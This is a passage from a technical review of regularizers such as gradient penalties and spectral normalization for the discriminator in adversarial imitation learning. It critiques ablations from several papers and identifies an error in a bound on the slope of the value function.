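| Gradient penalty | Near the expert |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | Barely better than the penalty alone |

The gap between the agents with and without the penalty was large on every task except the pendulum. From these results, Blondé and colleagues concluded that the penalty is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance "in our computational setting".

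They tested label smoothing without the penalty only on top of spectral normalization, so the improvement in the third row could come from label smoothing alone or from the combination. They did not test dropout, weight decay or mixup, though the sweep later ranked dropout and weight decay among its four best regularizers, level with the gradient penalty. Blondé and Kalousis had deliberately left weight decay off the discriminator in 2019, citing an earlier finding that it made a Wasserstein GAN's discriminator diverge.

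The positive-unlabeled loss of Xu and Denil failed on every task. On Hopper its return levelled off at about 1,000, a quarter of the expert's. Hopper gives one point per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that only stands until the episode ends scores about that much. Blondé and colleagues attribute the plateau to the same bias towards long episodes that the absorbing state is meant to remove. A reward they trained in advance and then froze produced similar plateaus. They note that Xu and Denil developed their loss for camera images. The loss also ranked in the sweep's lowest group.

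### The on-policy version

Blondé and colleagues repeated the test with on-policy GAIL, using 12-hour runs on the five tasks other than the pendulum. These agents reached peak performance without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they did so sooner than with it. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker2d, and it made the most striking difference on Humanoid, which agrees with the sweep.

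Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to bootstrapping, which lets a spike in the reward spread through the off-policy critic. The result fits this explanation but does not establish bootstrapping as the cause, because the two versions differ in several other ways. On-policy GAIL uses a stochastic policy, and its discriminator compares the expert with the current policy rather than with a buffer of old ones. It also discards each batch of experience after use, which gives its networks less opportunity to fit errors in the reward.

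A narrower test would keep the off-policy agent and change only how much it bootstraps. SAM's critic already sums the rewards from several steps before using its own estimate. If bootstrapping is the cause, removing the penalty should do less harm as the number of steps increases.

Another experiment examined how the penalty might help. SAM's policy is deterministic, so the gradient of the reward with respect to the action can pass straight into it, and the policy could learn from the discriminator as an image generator does. Blondé and colleagues added this gradient to the critic's only when the two pointed in similar directions. The two gradients almost never did, so the rule nearly always discarded the extra one and the results did not change. In these experiments, any effect of the penalty on the policy therefore comes through the critic.

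### Where the penalty applies

Blondé and colleagues compared three gradient penalties. WGAN-GP penalizes the discriminator's gradient on straight lines between expert and policy pairs, DRAGAN does so at expert pairs with added noise, and NAGARD, their own variant, does so at policy pairs with added noise. Each run lasted 48 hours, with a target slope of k = 1 and a penalty weight of λ = 10.

Each variant closed much of the gap left by removing the penalty, but WGAN-GP reached higher returns and trained more steadily on every task except the pendulum. The two noise-based variants gave very similar results, and their performance on Walker2d and HalfCheetah became erratic after peaking.

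Blondé and colleagues explain WGAN-GP's lead as a kind of automatic curriculum. The penalty smooths the reward along lines from the policy to the expert, so the reward increases gradually in the direction the policy needs to go. As the policy approaches the expert, these lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap. The noise in the other two variants never shrinks, so late in training they mostly apply the penalty at points the policy will not visit again.

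The size of the noise may matter more than where it is added. Its variance is 10, a standard deviation of about 3.2 in every coordinate, while the benchmark's observations usually stay between −5 and 5. Added to a state at the centre of that range, the noise pushes at least one of Hopper's 11 state coordinates outside it 74 percent of the time, and at least one of Ant's 111 almost always. DRAGAN and NAGARD were therefore mostly smoothing the discriminator at states that cannot occur, which also explains why it made little difference whether the noise was added to expert or policy states.

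Blondé and colleagues took the noise level from the original DRAGAN method and did not vary it. Their comparison is good evidence that WGAN-GP beats DRAGAN with this amount of noise on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about smoothing around the expert's data in general, because DRAGAN might have done better with noise a tenth as large.

### The target slope and the weight

A grid search over k and λ showed that the effect of each setting depends on the other. With k = 0, agents performed poorly unless λ was very small, whereas with k = 1, lowering λ made the results worse. Blondé and colleagues describe the target k = 0 as far too restrictive for the agent to learn anything, unless the penalty enforces it only loosely.

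The cart example shows the same pattern. As before, the policy's data is at 0.5 metres, the expert's is at 1 metre, and the logit is a straight line that crosses zero halfway between them. This time the penalty applies to the probability D, as in Blondé and colleagues' formula, and is averaged over the interval between the two points. The table gives the logit slope that minimizes the total loss.

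| Weight λ | Logit slope per metre with k = 0 | Logit slope per metre with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 29 | 29 |

At λ = 10 and k = 0 the discriminator is nearly flat. The reward −ln(1 − D) rises by only 0.05 between the policy's position and the mark, too little to guide the policy much. With k = 1 and the same weight it rises by 1.10, close to the useful discriminator in the earlier example. Reducing λ makes both discriminators steeper, so the one with k = 0 becomes useful while the one with k = 1 stops being useful. Below λ = 0.1 the choice of k hardly matters, because the penalty is too weak to enforce either value.

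The sweep arrived at different settings, with λ = 1 best and k = 0 better on average. These conflict less with Blondé and colleagues' settings than they appear to, because Orsini and colleagues penalized the slope of the logit. For the same cart, their version with λ = 1 and k = 1 gives a logit slope of 1.1 per metre, a quarter of the slope under Blondé and colleagues' preferred setting. Copying λ and k from one paper into the other's code therefore produces a different discriminator.

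Because the one-sided and two-sided penalties gave similar results, Blondé and colleagues infer that limiting the slope is enough and that pushing it up to the target adds nothing. But the cross-entropy loss already pushes the slope up wherever the two data sets separate, so a one-sided penalty with k = 1 still leaves a discriminator with a useful slope. The failure at k = 0 shows that the limit can be too low.

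### Measuring the slope where the policy goes

Because a penalty guarantees nothing away from the points it samples, Blondé and colleagues measured the slope at the state-action pairs that the trained policy visits during evaluation, using the score

exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²)

which equals 1 if the slope of D is at most k and falls towards 0 as it exceeds k. With k = 1, a slope of 2 scores 0.37 and a slope of 3 scores 0.02. They call this the validity of a pair, and they recorded it in 48-hour runs.

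| Penalty | Validity |
|---|---|
| None | Near 0 |
| DRAGAN or NAGARD, λ = 10 | Between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task |
| WGAN-GP, λ = 0.001 | Often near 0 |
| WGAN-GP, λ = 1 | 1 on some tasks, slightly below on others |
| WGAN-GP, λ = 10 | 1 |

Returns were low in settings with low validity, intermediate where validity was intermediate, and high where it was high. Blondé and colleagues conclude that validity is a good predictor of return and describe the correlation as strong. They base this on comparing the curves and do not calculate a coefficient.

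The comparison establishes that the penalty smooths the discriminator, which evidently doesn't become smooth by itself in this setting. It is weaker evidence that smoothness causes the high returns, because in every comparison the form or weight of the penalty changed smoothness and returns together. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, since a policy close to the expert visits pairs near the sampled lines, where the penalty has already flattened D.

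Blondé and colleagues' own result with spectral normalization is hard to reconcile with this account. With activations such as ReLUs, spectral normalization caps the logit's slope at 1 everywhere. The slope of D is then at most 1/4, so every pair has a validity of 1. Yet the agents with spectral normalization learned little. Blondé and colleagues measured validity only for the gradient penalties and for the agent without one, not for spectral normalization. If their implementation enforced the cap on every layer, these agents imitated poorly despite perfect validity, so a bounded slope is not sufficient.

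One possible explanation for these conflicting results is that the slope has to lie within a range. Spectral normalization may have flattened this discriminator too much, just as a target of zero did. But spectral normalization came first in the sweep, so the same cap can be about right under other conditions.

The score can also mislead because it uses the slope of D rather than that of the logit or the reward. For example, the steep cart discriminator's logit rises by 40 per metre, but at half a metre D is so saturated that its slope is only 0.0018. The validity there is 1, even though the reward is useless. High validity can therefore mean a smooth discriminator or an overconfident one. Low validity is easier to interpret, because a score below 0.05 requires D to have a slope above 2.7, and thus the logit to have a slope of at least 11.

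In a last experiment, Blondé and colleagues kept the usual gradient penalty, which smooths the reward, and tried to make the value function smoother still. They trained a model to predict the environment's next state and scaled down the reward wherever that prediction was very sensitive to its inputs. In 96-hour runs on Hopper, the only environment they tested, the agents learned to avoid the sensitive regions and their returns varied less from run to run, but they learned no faster and their final returns were no higher.

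### The conflict with the sweep

Orsini and colleagues describe the earlier study as the one most similar to theirs, but object that it relied on a single configuration. The results conflict on two points. Agents with no regularizer failed in the earlier study but succeeded in theirs, and spectral normalization, which had barely helped in the earlier study, ranked first in theirs.

The 30-seed follow-up to the sweep is the fairest comparison, because it too fixed most settings and varied the regularizer.

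| Setting | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues' follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | SAM with two additions from TD3 | SAC |
| Initial policy | Random | Pretrained by behavioural cloning |
| Reward | −ln(1 − D) | AIRL reward |
| Inputs to the discriminator | Not normalized | Best of three options for each regularizer and task |
| Discriminator's learning rate | Same for every variant | Best value for each regularizer and task |
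| Gradient penalty acts on | D | Logit |
| Independent runs | 5 | 30 |

The discriminator's learning rate is the most likely cause of the first conflict. Unregularized agents in the sweep did best when the discriminator learned at least 100 times more slowly than the policy, and the follow-up gave them such a rate. Blondé and colleagues ran all their variants in the same base setting, so they did not slow the discriminator when they removed the penalty. The learning rate may not explain everything, because the sweep reports the 95th percentile at each rate, which doesn't show whether a typical unregularized agent collapses at an ordinary rate or just does somewhat worse. Training SAM without the penalty at a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would be a direct test.

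**Input normalization.** Blondé and colleagues normalized observations for the policy and the critic but not for the discriminator, where normalization mostly hurt. The sweep applied each option to all the networks at once, so it did not include this combination. This difference matters most for spectral normalization, which has no adjustable strength. Its cap of 1 can be strict in the original units and loose after normalization, and the follow-up used the better option for each task. A cap that was too strict for unnormalized inputs would explain the poor result in one study and the first place in the other, though neither group tested this.

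**Algorithm.** SAM's deterministic policy can settle on a very narrow peak in the critic's estimates. SAC has to keep some randomness in its actions, so it gains little from a peak narrower than that spread and should be less vulnerable to a spiky reward. However, Orsini and colleagues found that SAC, TD3 and a third off-policy algorithm performed similarly overall. That result pools all the regularizers, so it could hide a weakness that appears only without a regularizer.

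The sweep's raw results could narrow this down without any new training. TD3 is close to Blondé and colleagues' version of SAM, and the main sweep should contain about 350 runs per task that combine TD3 with the reward −ln(1 − D) and no regularizer, around 60 at each learning rate. If those runs fail at ordinary learning rates and succeed at the lowest, the learning rate explains the conflict. If they fail at every learning rate while the SAC runs succeed, the choice of algorithm explains it.

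The two groups also disagree about the reward. Blondé and colleagues found −ln(1 − D) far better than the AIRL reward, while in the sweep the AIRL reward did best with demonstrations from trained agents. The penalty may explain part of this difference. Limiting the slope of D does not limit the slope of the AIRL reward when D is near 0 or 1, but limiting the slope of the logit does, because that reward is the logit.

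The choice of reward might also have enabled the unregularized agents to learn in the follow-up. With the steep cart discriminator, −ln(1 − D) is practically zero wherever the policy has been, whereas the AIRL reward climbs steadily from −30 at the start of the track to −10 at half a metre and 10 at the mark, which gives the policy a slope it could follow. The slopes that Blondé and colleagues measured are evidence against this explanation, because a discriminator with outputs near 0 or 1 everywhere would have scored a validity near 1, and theirs scored near 0. But a failing robot falls within a few steps of the start, where the expert's episodes also begin, so the measurement may describe only the small region where the two data sets are close together.

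**Time budget.** Longer training did not help, since the agents without a penalty still did badly in runs of 48 hours.

Pretraining the policy is an unlikely cause. Orsini and colleagues found that it helped very little on most tasks, because the untrained critic and discriminator quickly spoiled the pretrained policy.

Whether the penalty is applied to D or to the logit cannot explain the first conflict, because the agents involved had no penalty. This choice affects only how the two groups' best values of λ and k compare, and how well each group's gradient penalty performed against the other regularizers.

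### What one configuration can establish

The ablation shows that removing the penalty causes failure in this program with these settings. Five runs are enough to show this because the effect is so large. The penalty is also sufficient on its own in this setup, and label smoothing adds almost nothing to it. Anyone running similar code with an ordinary discriminator learning rate has good reason to keep the penalty.

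A fixed-configuration ablation cannot establish that every off-policy imitation learner needs a gradient penalty. Blondé and Kalousis designed SAM with the penalty in the loss, and the later study's default agent kept it, so that agent's other settings suit a discriminator with a penalty. Removing only the penalty therefore cannot separate the penalty's own effect from its fit with those settings. Spectral normalization and the positive-unlabeled loss were also at a disadvantage because they were tested under the same settings. A fair ranking would have required choosing a learning rate and input scaling for each of them, as the follow-up to the sweep did.

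The sweep succeeded without a regularizer, but Orsini and colleagues used the true return to choose the learning rate and normalization for each task. Blondé and colleagues' agent with the penalty reached near-expert returns on several tasks without separate tuning for each, which is an advantage for a user who has only demonstrations and no true return to tune with.

### Is smoothness necessary?

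In the 2022 revision, Blondé and colleagues call the two studies "complementary" because, in their view, the sweep's best regularizers all encourage smoothness, directly or indirectly. They add that their own worst results came from leaving the discriminator's slope unconstrained, and they take the computing power spent on the sweep as a sign of how hard the problem is.

The reply addresses the ranking of the regularizers but not the stronger objection, which is that unregularized agents did well on the four shared tasks. The amount of computation used in the sweep doesn't answer that objection either, because most of it went into searching for good settings, and anyone can now reuse most of the values it found without repeating the search.

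Part of the dispute comes from using "necessary" for two different claims. One is that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty or some other explicit regularizer, which is false for these four tasks. The other is that it needs a smooth reward, whatever makes it smooth, and this is still an open question. A small discriminator that learns very slowly and trains on millions of old transitions might be quite smooth without a regularization term in its loss.

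Blondé and colleagues' measurement could test the smoothness claim if applied to the follow-up's unregularized agents, using the slope of the reward instead of the slope of D. Small slopes would mean that the slow learning rate had kept the reward smooth without the penalty, and the claim would still stand. Large slopes in agents that imitate well would refute it. Without such a measurement, the claim could become circular, because any method that works can be counted as one that smooths.

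## Ablations inside method papers of 2025 and 2026

Most newer evidence about discriminator regularizers comes from papers that introduce an algorithm and, often in an appendix, switch one regularizer on or off. These papers cover tasks that the two earlier studies left out, including traffic, miniature video games, poker and a robot arm controlled by a 7-billion-parameter model. In all of these papers, the discriminator keeps training alongside the policy. Their results differ widely. Removing spectral normalization stopped one method from learning, while adding a gradient penalty made another worse.

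### A method that fails without spectral normalization

Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, train an off-policy imitator without a gradient penalty, six years after Blondé argued that such agents need one. Instead of a classifier, they adapt random network distillation, so that the predictor learns not only to reproduce the random network's outputs on the expert's data but also to miss them on the agent's data. If m(x) is the mismatch between the two outputs for an input x, the predictor minimizes

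E_expert[m(x)] − E_agent[m(x)]

and the agent's reward is e^(−m(x)), which lies between 0 and 1 before rescaling. Both networks use spectral normalization in every layer. When Blondé and colleagues removed it, training collapsed completely. They ran their ablations with four seeds and show this result as learning curves.

Much of the collapse comes from the form of the loss. The mismatch loss, as written, has no minimum, because a larger mismatch on the agent's data always lowers it. Without a Lipschitz bound, the mismatch can keep growing wherever the agent goes, and the reward there falls towards zero. With a bound of 1, the lowest possible loss is minus the Wasserstein distance between the two data sets. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero even without a bound, so a classifier gains less and less from growing more confident. The ablation therefore confirms that a Wasserstein-type objective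 needs its bound, but it is weak evidence about discriminators trained with cross-entropy.

The predictor also has a high learning rate of 10⁻³, which is 1,000 times the rate at which unregularized discriminators did best in the sweep. The ablation did not include a slower predictor, so it doesn't show whether a lower learning rate could have replaced the normalization here too.

It is surprising that spectral normalization was enough, because it had barely helped in the 2020 ablations, which also left the discriminator's inputs unnormalized. The difference may be that Blondé and colleagues now divide each batch of rewards by the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles. In the cart example, a slope limit of 1 left a reward of 0.58 at the nearest policy data and 0.83 at the mark. Dividing by a gap of 0.25 would increase that difference to 1, so a strict limit would no longer leave the agent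 with a weak reward signal. Blondé and colleagues introduced the rescaling to compare different mismatch functions fairly and did not test whether it explains why spectral normalization was enough.

They also say that omitting the gradient penalty saves computation, since the penalty roughly doubles the computation in the discriminator's backward pass. This saving is hard to see in the speed of the whole algorithm. Their method ran at 712 steps per second on Humanoid and 967 on Walker2d, compared with 741 and 953 for a standard off-policy AIL agent with the penalty.

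Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a simulated humanoid with 23 actuated parts on motion-capture recordings. Their discriminator takes the body's state and a code for the intended behaviour as input, and its logit is the reward for an off-policy critic. They reportedly found training unstable without a gradient penalty, got the best results with a weight of 10, and did better with the WGAN-GP form than with the simplified one. The same form and weight worked best in the 2020 ablations.

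### Traffic simulation, where smoothness hurts

*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses AIL to simulate traffic. One shared policy controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene, up to 128 in total, for eight seconds. The policy first learns by behavioural cloning from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. PPO then fine-tunes it with a discriminator's reward. The benchmark's realism score measures how closely simulated speeds, distances, collisions and road departures match the recordings.

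In the standard approach, one discriminator scores each road user based on everything nearby. A car that drives well can receive a low reward because two of its neighbours have collided. When Guo and colleagues included more neighbours in the discriminator's input, its scores became more variable and the traffic became less realistic. Their method, DecompGAIL, scores each car against the map and against each neighbour separately, which leaves out how the neighbours interact with each other.

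They then added three gradient penalties to both versions, each with a weight of 1. R2 works like R1 but evaluates the slope at the policy's data instead of the expert's. The collision and off-road columns are the benchmark's component scores for those events, and higher is better in every column.

| Discriminator | Penalty | Realism | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.7674 | 0.9494 | 0.9464 |
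| Standard | WGAN-GP | 0.7723 | 0.9538 | 0.9322 |
| Standard | R1 | 0.7776 | 0.9704 | 0.9370 |
| Standard | R2 | 0.7706 | 0.9484 | 0.9258 |
| DecompGAIL | None | 0.7889 | 0.9837 | 0.9529 |
| DecompGAIL | WGAN-GP | 0.7865 | 0.9796 | 0.9441 |
| DecompGAIL | R1 | 0.7861 | 0.9734 | 0.9493 |
| DecompGAIL | R2 | 0.7840 | 0.9743 | 0.9469 |

The cloned policy scored 0.7836 before any adversarial training. Fine-tuning it with the standard discriminator made the traffic less realistic, and the best penalty reversed about 60 percent of that decline. DecompGAIL improved on the cloned policy by 0.0053. Adding WGAN-GP or R1 to DecompGAIL removed about half of that improvement, and adding R2 removed nearly all of it.

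Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the gradient penalty, which suppresses the sharp changes in output that the discriminator needs to detect abrupt events, such as a car leaving the road or touching another vehicle. A car 10 centimetres inside the road edge is ordinary, but one 10 centimetres outside it is rare. To move D from 0.9 to 0.1 across those 20 centimetres, the logit has to change by 22 per metre. With a slope of 1 per metre, D would only go from 0.525 to 0.475, and the reward would barely change when the car left the road.

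By contrast, the cart's policy was half a metre from the expert, and only a gradual slope in the discriminator's output could lead it across the gap. The cloned traffic policy already drives much like the recordings, so the discriminator mainly needs to catch occasional errors. A slope limit that helps a poor policy find the expert can therefore hide the remaining mistakes of a good one. If so, a penalty might be most useful early in training and should then be relaxed. Guo and colleagues did not try relaxing it.

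Their results only partly support the explanation. The off-road score fell under every penalty with both discriminators, as expected if blurred boundaries were the cause. The collision score also fell under every penalty with DecompGAIL, but with the standard discriminator R1 raised it from 0.9494 to 0.9704. The penalty probably has competing effects, making the standard discriminator's scores less noisy, as Guo and colleagues suggest, but also blurring the boundaries. DecompGAIL has already removed much of the noise, so the penalty mostly just blurs its boundaries.

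The experiment has two main weaknesses. It tested only one penalty weight, so it doesn't show whether a milder penalty, such as 0.1, would have left the boundaries sharp enough. Guo and colleagues also don't report how many training seeds they used, and the penalties changed DecompGAIL's realism by only 0.002 to 0.005. Differences this small matter to competitors, because the top five entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard are within 0.002 of each other, but without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of the change is due to chance.

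Changing the discriminator's input had a larger effect than any penalty. Splitting up the standard discriminator raised realism by 0.0215, about twice as much as R1 did. When a discriminator relies on irrelevant information, removing that information may work better than smoothing its response to all its inputs.

### Changing the reward formula changes the ranking

Chirra and colleagues looked for a better way to turn the logit into a reward. They had a language model combine and modify existing formulas, trained policies with 200 candidates on the miniature Space Invaders game, and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the expert. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

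½·sigmoid(h)·(tanh(h) + 1)

and always lies between 0 and 1. They then compared it with GAIL's reward under five kinds of discriminator regularization, using PPO on Space Invaders and two other games from the same collection, Asterix and Breakout. The table gives average scores over 16 seeds, where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1. The columns without Asterix average the published results for the other two games.

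| Regularizer | GAIL, all three games | GAIL, without Asterix | DAIL, all three games | DAIL, without Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With GAIL's reward, the unregularized discriminator ranked first and spectral normalization last, which nearly reverses the ranking from the sweep. The unregularized discriminator ranked first because of its results on Asterix, where its agents scored 1.18 and those with a gradient penalty scored 0.52. On the other two games, the gradient penalty and the entropy bonus both beat no regularizer. The Asterix results may not measure imitation, because an agent that scores 1.18 outperforms the expert it should be copying.

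The result for spectral normalization is harder to dismiss, because the regularizer scored below 0.5 on every game with GAIL's reward. With DAIL's reward, it did about as well as no regularization. The size of the logits may explain the difference, since spectral normalization keeps them small. If they range from −0.5 for poor behaviour to 0 for good behaviour, GAIL's reward goes from 0.47 to 0.69, and most of it is a bonus for staying alive. DAIL's reward goes from 0.10 to 0.25, so good behaviour gets two and a half times as much reward as poor behaviour. Episodes in these games vary in length, so GAIL's bonus can favour survival over imitation. Chirra and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could do so by subtracting a constant from GAIL's reward.

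Sixteen seeds are enough to make the larger gaps credible. The difference of 0.12 between no regularizer and the gradient penalty, for example, is about 2.4 standard errors. The regularizers' hyperparameters are a bigger concern, because Chirra and colleagues took them from the sweep, which used different tasks, learning algorithms and learning rates. Their discriminator learns at 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate that Orsini and colleagues recommended. The sweep's best weight decay, λ = 10, would therefore shrink the weights ten times as fast as at the recommended rate.

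In this group of experiments, these games are also the closest to image input for the discriminator. Each observation is a small grid that marks the positions of objects. It has no lighting or texture that the discriminator could use to identify the expert, which is the problem Xu and Denil described with real camera images. The comparison also leaves out dropout and mixup, although both did better than the entropy bonus in the sweep.

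### Adding a penalty to an already regularized discriminator

In Zhu and Wang's robot experiment, the student is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The simulated task is to put an object on a plate. The discriminator receives only eight joint positions, not the images. Its default training already includes label smoothing, weak weight decay and replay of the last four batches of student data.

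Zhu and Wang trained several branches from the same checkpoint, taken after 150 training steps. One branch added a gradient penalty with a weight of 10. Another made four passes over each batch instead of one when updating the policy.

| Run | Step | Success at any point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 150 | 68.8% | 46.5% |
| Default | 280 | 66.4% | 44.1% |
| With gradient penalty | 300 | 69.1% | 41.0% |
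| With four policy passes | 300 | 76.6% | 58.6% |

The penalty made no clear difference. Each percentage comes from 256 test episodes and has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the drop from 46.5 to 41.0 percent could be chance. Each branch also has only one training run, and the default run has no evaluation at step 300 for comparison.

Zhu and Wang add that they cannot tell from their records whether the penalty was applied to the probability or to the logit. A penalty with the same weight restrains the logit much less when applied to the probability, so the branch may have tested either a strong penalty or a weak one.

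The earlier, failed runs are more informative. The first discriminator had no regularizer and received 100 updates per training step. It soon distinguished teacher from student with almost 99.8 percent accuracy, and the student's success rate was 25.4 percent, slightly below its initial 26.2 percent. Label smoothing and fewer updates lowered the discriminator's accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent, but the success rate stayed at about 26 percent. A later version with joint positions only, the logit as reward, weight decay and replay ended with a success rate of 26.2 percent.

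With the same discriminator recipe, raising the policy's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ took success to 68.8 percent. The runs also differ in other ways, including length, so they don't establish the exact cause. But they illustrate how a comparison of regularizers can show little difference because the policy is learning too slowly to benefit from a better reward. A temporary rise in success during training can also be misleading, since a student trained on random noise as its reward briefly reached 42 percent success in its training episodes.

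Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe the effects of spectral normalization only qualitatively in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*. Instead of using a policy network, their agent samples 512 candidate action sequences at each step, predicts where each would lead, and scores them with the discriminator's logit and a learned value function. They report that spectral normalization on the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance, but that it made no noticeable difference on the value network.

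For a small real car that learned from a single demonstration, Han and colleagues also penalized the discriminator's squared weights, with a coefficient of 0.001, and this appeared to stabilize training. They did not use the penalty in simulation. The real-car experiment also used a different ratio of value updates to discriminator updates, so the apparent stabilization cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. They acknowledge that they did not study some of these features rigorously.

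Spectral normalization is interesting for planning because a planner uses the discriminator to score imagined states that neither the expert nor the agent has visited, and a gradient penalty guarantees nothing at those states. An experiment comparing the two regularizers could show whether this matters in practice.

### Noise on the policy's actions

Additive input noise has been tested far less than the other regularizers. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of it in an agent for two-player limit Texas hold'em poker and for several standard control tasks. The method adds Gaussian noise to the policy's actions before they reach the discriminator and reduces the noise as training goes on.

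Silue and colleagues add noise on the policy's side to give the discriminator more examples of bad actions. Their policy also learns directly from the expert's actions by supervised learning, so it gets close to the expert too quickly. The discriminator then sees few bad actions and may overfit to the good ones. The usual reason for adding noise is instead to make the expert's and the policy's data overlap.

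Adding noise only to the policy's actions has a side effect that adding it to both data sets avoids. Even when the policy already matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator can still tell the two apart, and it scores the expert's typical actions above 0.5 and unusual ones below. The reward therefore keeps pushing the policy towards the expert's typical actions. This could make the policy more stable, but it could also remove variation that is part of good play, such as bluffing in poker. Reducing the noise over time limits this distortion.

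Silue and colleagues report that their agent learned faster and more stably than AIRL, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. Their agent also has the supervised loss on its actions, and its discriminator trains on the environment's true rewards where these are available for the demonstrations. Either addition alone could explain the improvement, and the second gives the agent information that AIRL never receives. A fair test would keep both supervised losses and vary only the noise.

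### How much these ablations can establish

| Regularizer | Task and source | Effect | Main weakness of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization, removed | Simulated robots, Blondé and colleagues | Learning collapses | The loss needs a bound in theory; no slower predictor tested |
| Gradient penalty | Simulated humanoid, Tirinzoni and colleagues | Reportedly unstable without it | The penalty is part of the method's own design |
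| Three gradient penalties, standard discriminator | Traffic, Guo and colleagues | Realism rises by 0.003 to 0.010 | One weight; no seed count |
| Three gradient penalties, DecompGAIL | Traffic, Guo and colleagues | Realism falls by 0.002 to 0.005 | One weight; no seed count |
| Four regularizers and none | Miniature video games, Chirra and colleagues | Order depends on the reward formula | Hyperparameters from other tasks; one game changes the order |
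| Gradient penalty, added | Robot arm, Zhu and Wang | No clear change | One run; checkpoints don't match |
| Spectral normalization; squared-weight penalty | Simulated and real driving, Han and colleagues | Both appeared to help | Impressions only |
| Noise on policy actions | Poker and control tasks, Silue and colleagues | Unknown | Tested together with other changes |

A total collapse is convincing even with four seeds. If removing spectral normalization made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that all four runs without it did worse than all four runs with it. Four seeds are too few to establish smaller effects. With four seeds instead of 16, the 0.12 gap between no regularizer and the gradient penalty in Chirra and colleagues' comparison would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

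Tuning biases these ablations, and more seeds would not remove that bias. As in the 2020 ablations, a method's other settings suit the regularizer it was developed with. The results fit this pattern. The method of Blondé and colleagues was built with spectral normalization and fails without it, and every gradient penalty worsens the method of Guo and colleagues, which was built without one.

Gradient penalties improved the standard traffic discriminator, the baseline for DecompGAIL. GAIL, the baseline for DAIL, had a better average over the three games when Chirra and colleagues removed their usual gradient penalty. In both cases the default regularization suited the new method better than the baseline, which can inflate the new method's lead. DecompGAIL beats the unpenalized standard discriminator by 0.0215, but only by 0.0113 if that discriminator gets R1. DAIL's lead over GAIL shrinks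 less, from 0.12 with the gradient penalty to 0.11 when each formula gets its best regularizer.

Selective reporting adds to the problem. Researchers have good reason to publish an ablation that justifies a component they kept, but if a regularizer makes no difference, they may delete it from the code without reporting the result. A count of papers that found a regularizer helpful would therefore overstate how often it helps. Zhu and Wang's list of failed configurations is useful partly because such lists are rare.

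A better design need not take much more compute. Blondé and colleagues used 92 training runs for their ablations. Training with and without spectral normalization at three learning rates for the predictor, with four seeds each, would take 24 runs on one task. If the unnormalized version recovered at the lowest rate, slow learning would substitute for the bound even with a Wasserstein-type loss. If it failed at all three rates, the evidence that this method needs the bound would no longer depend on a single learning rate.

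## Theory: what a bounded slope does and does not guarantee

Blondé and colleagues use a theorem to explain why their agents needed a gradient penalty. According to the theorem, if the discriminator's reward has a bounded slope, so does the value function that the critic approximates. The proof contains an error that makes the bound too small, by a factor of about 14 in a simple case with a discount factor of 0.99. A weaker version of the theorem is correct, but its conditions rarely hold for simulated robots.

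### From reward slope to value slope

The theorem assumes that the environment and the policy μ are both deterministic, with a function f giving the next state. It also assumes that f, μ and the reward are differentiable, although the argument still holds if they have kinks like those of a ReLU. The bound depends on four quantities.

- **δ** is the largest slope of the reward over all state-action pairs.
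- **A** is the largest norm of the matrix of f's partial derivatives. It measures how much one step of the dynamics can amplify a small change in the state or action.
- **B** is the same for the policy, so it measures how strongly the action reacts to a small change in the state.
- **C** combines the two as A²·max(1, B²).

A small change to the current state-action pair changes the immediate reward by at most δ per unit. It also changes the next state, and through it the next action and every later reward. By induction, Blondé and colleagues bound the slope of the reward k steps later, with respect to the current pair, by δ·C^(k/2). The value Q is the discounted sum of these rewards. For an endless episode with discount factor γ, they conclude that

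‖∇Q‖ ≤ δ/√(1 − γ²C), provided that γ²C < 1.

### The error in the proof

The gradient of Q is a sum of vectors, one for each future reward. The proof bounds the squared norm of this sum by the sum of the squared norms. Blondé and colleagues call this step the triangle inequality, but that is a different statement, and the step fails whenever the vectors point in similar directions. For example, with two vectors that both equal 1, the squared norm of the sum is (1 + 1)² = 4 and the sum of the squared norms is 1² + 1² = 2.

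The theorem fails in a very simple environment. Suppose the state is a single number that never changes, the policy always chooses the same action, and the reward is δ times the state. Then A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards add up to 100δ times the state, so the value has a slope of 100δ, but the stated bound is 7.1δ. The bound fails even for an episode of two steps, where the slope is 1.99δ and the bound is 1.41δ.

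The actual triangle inequality bounds the norm of a sum by the sum of the norms. Applied to the same vectors, it gives

‖∇Q‖ ≤ δ/(1 − γ√C)

under the same condition, since γ²C < 1 means the same as γ√C < 1. In the example this bound is exactly 100δ, so no smaller formula in δ, γ and C can be correct. The table compares the two bounds for an episode of 1,000 steps, the length of a full locomotion episode.

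| γ√C | Stated bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2δ | 2δ |
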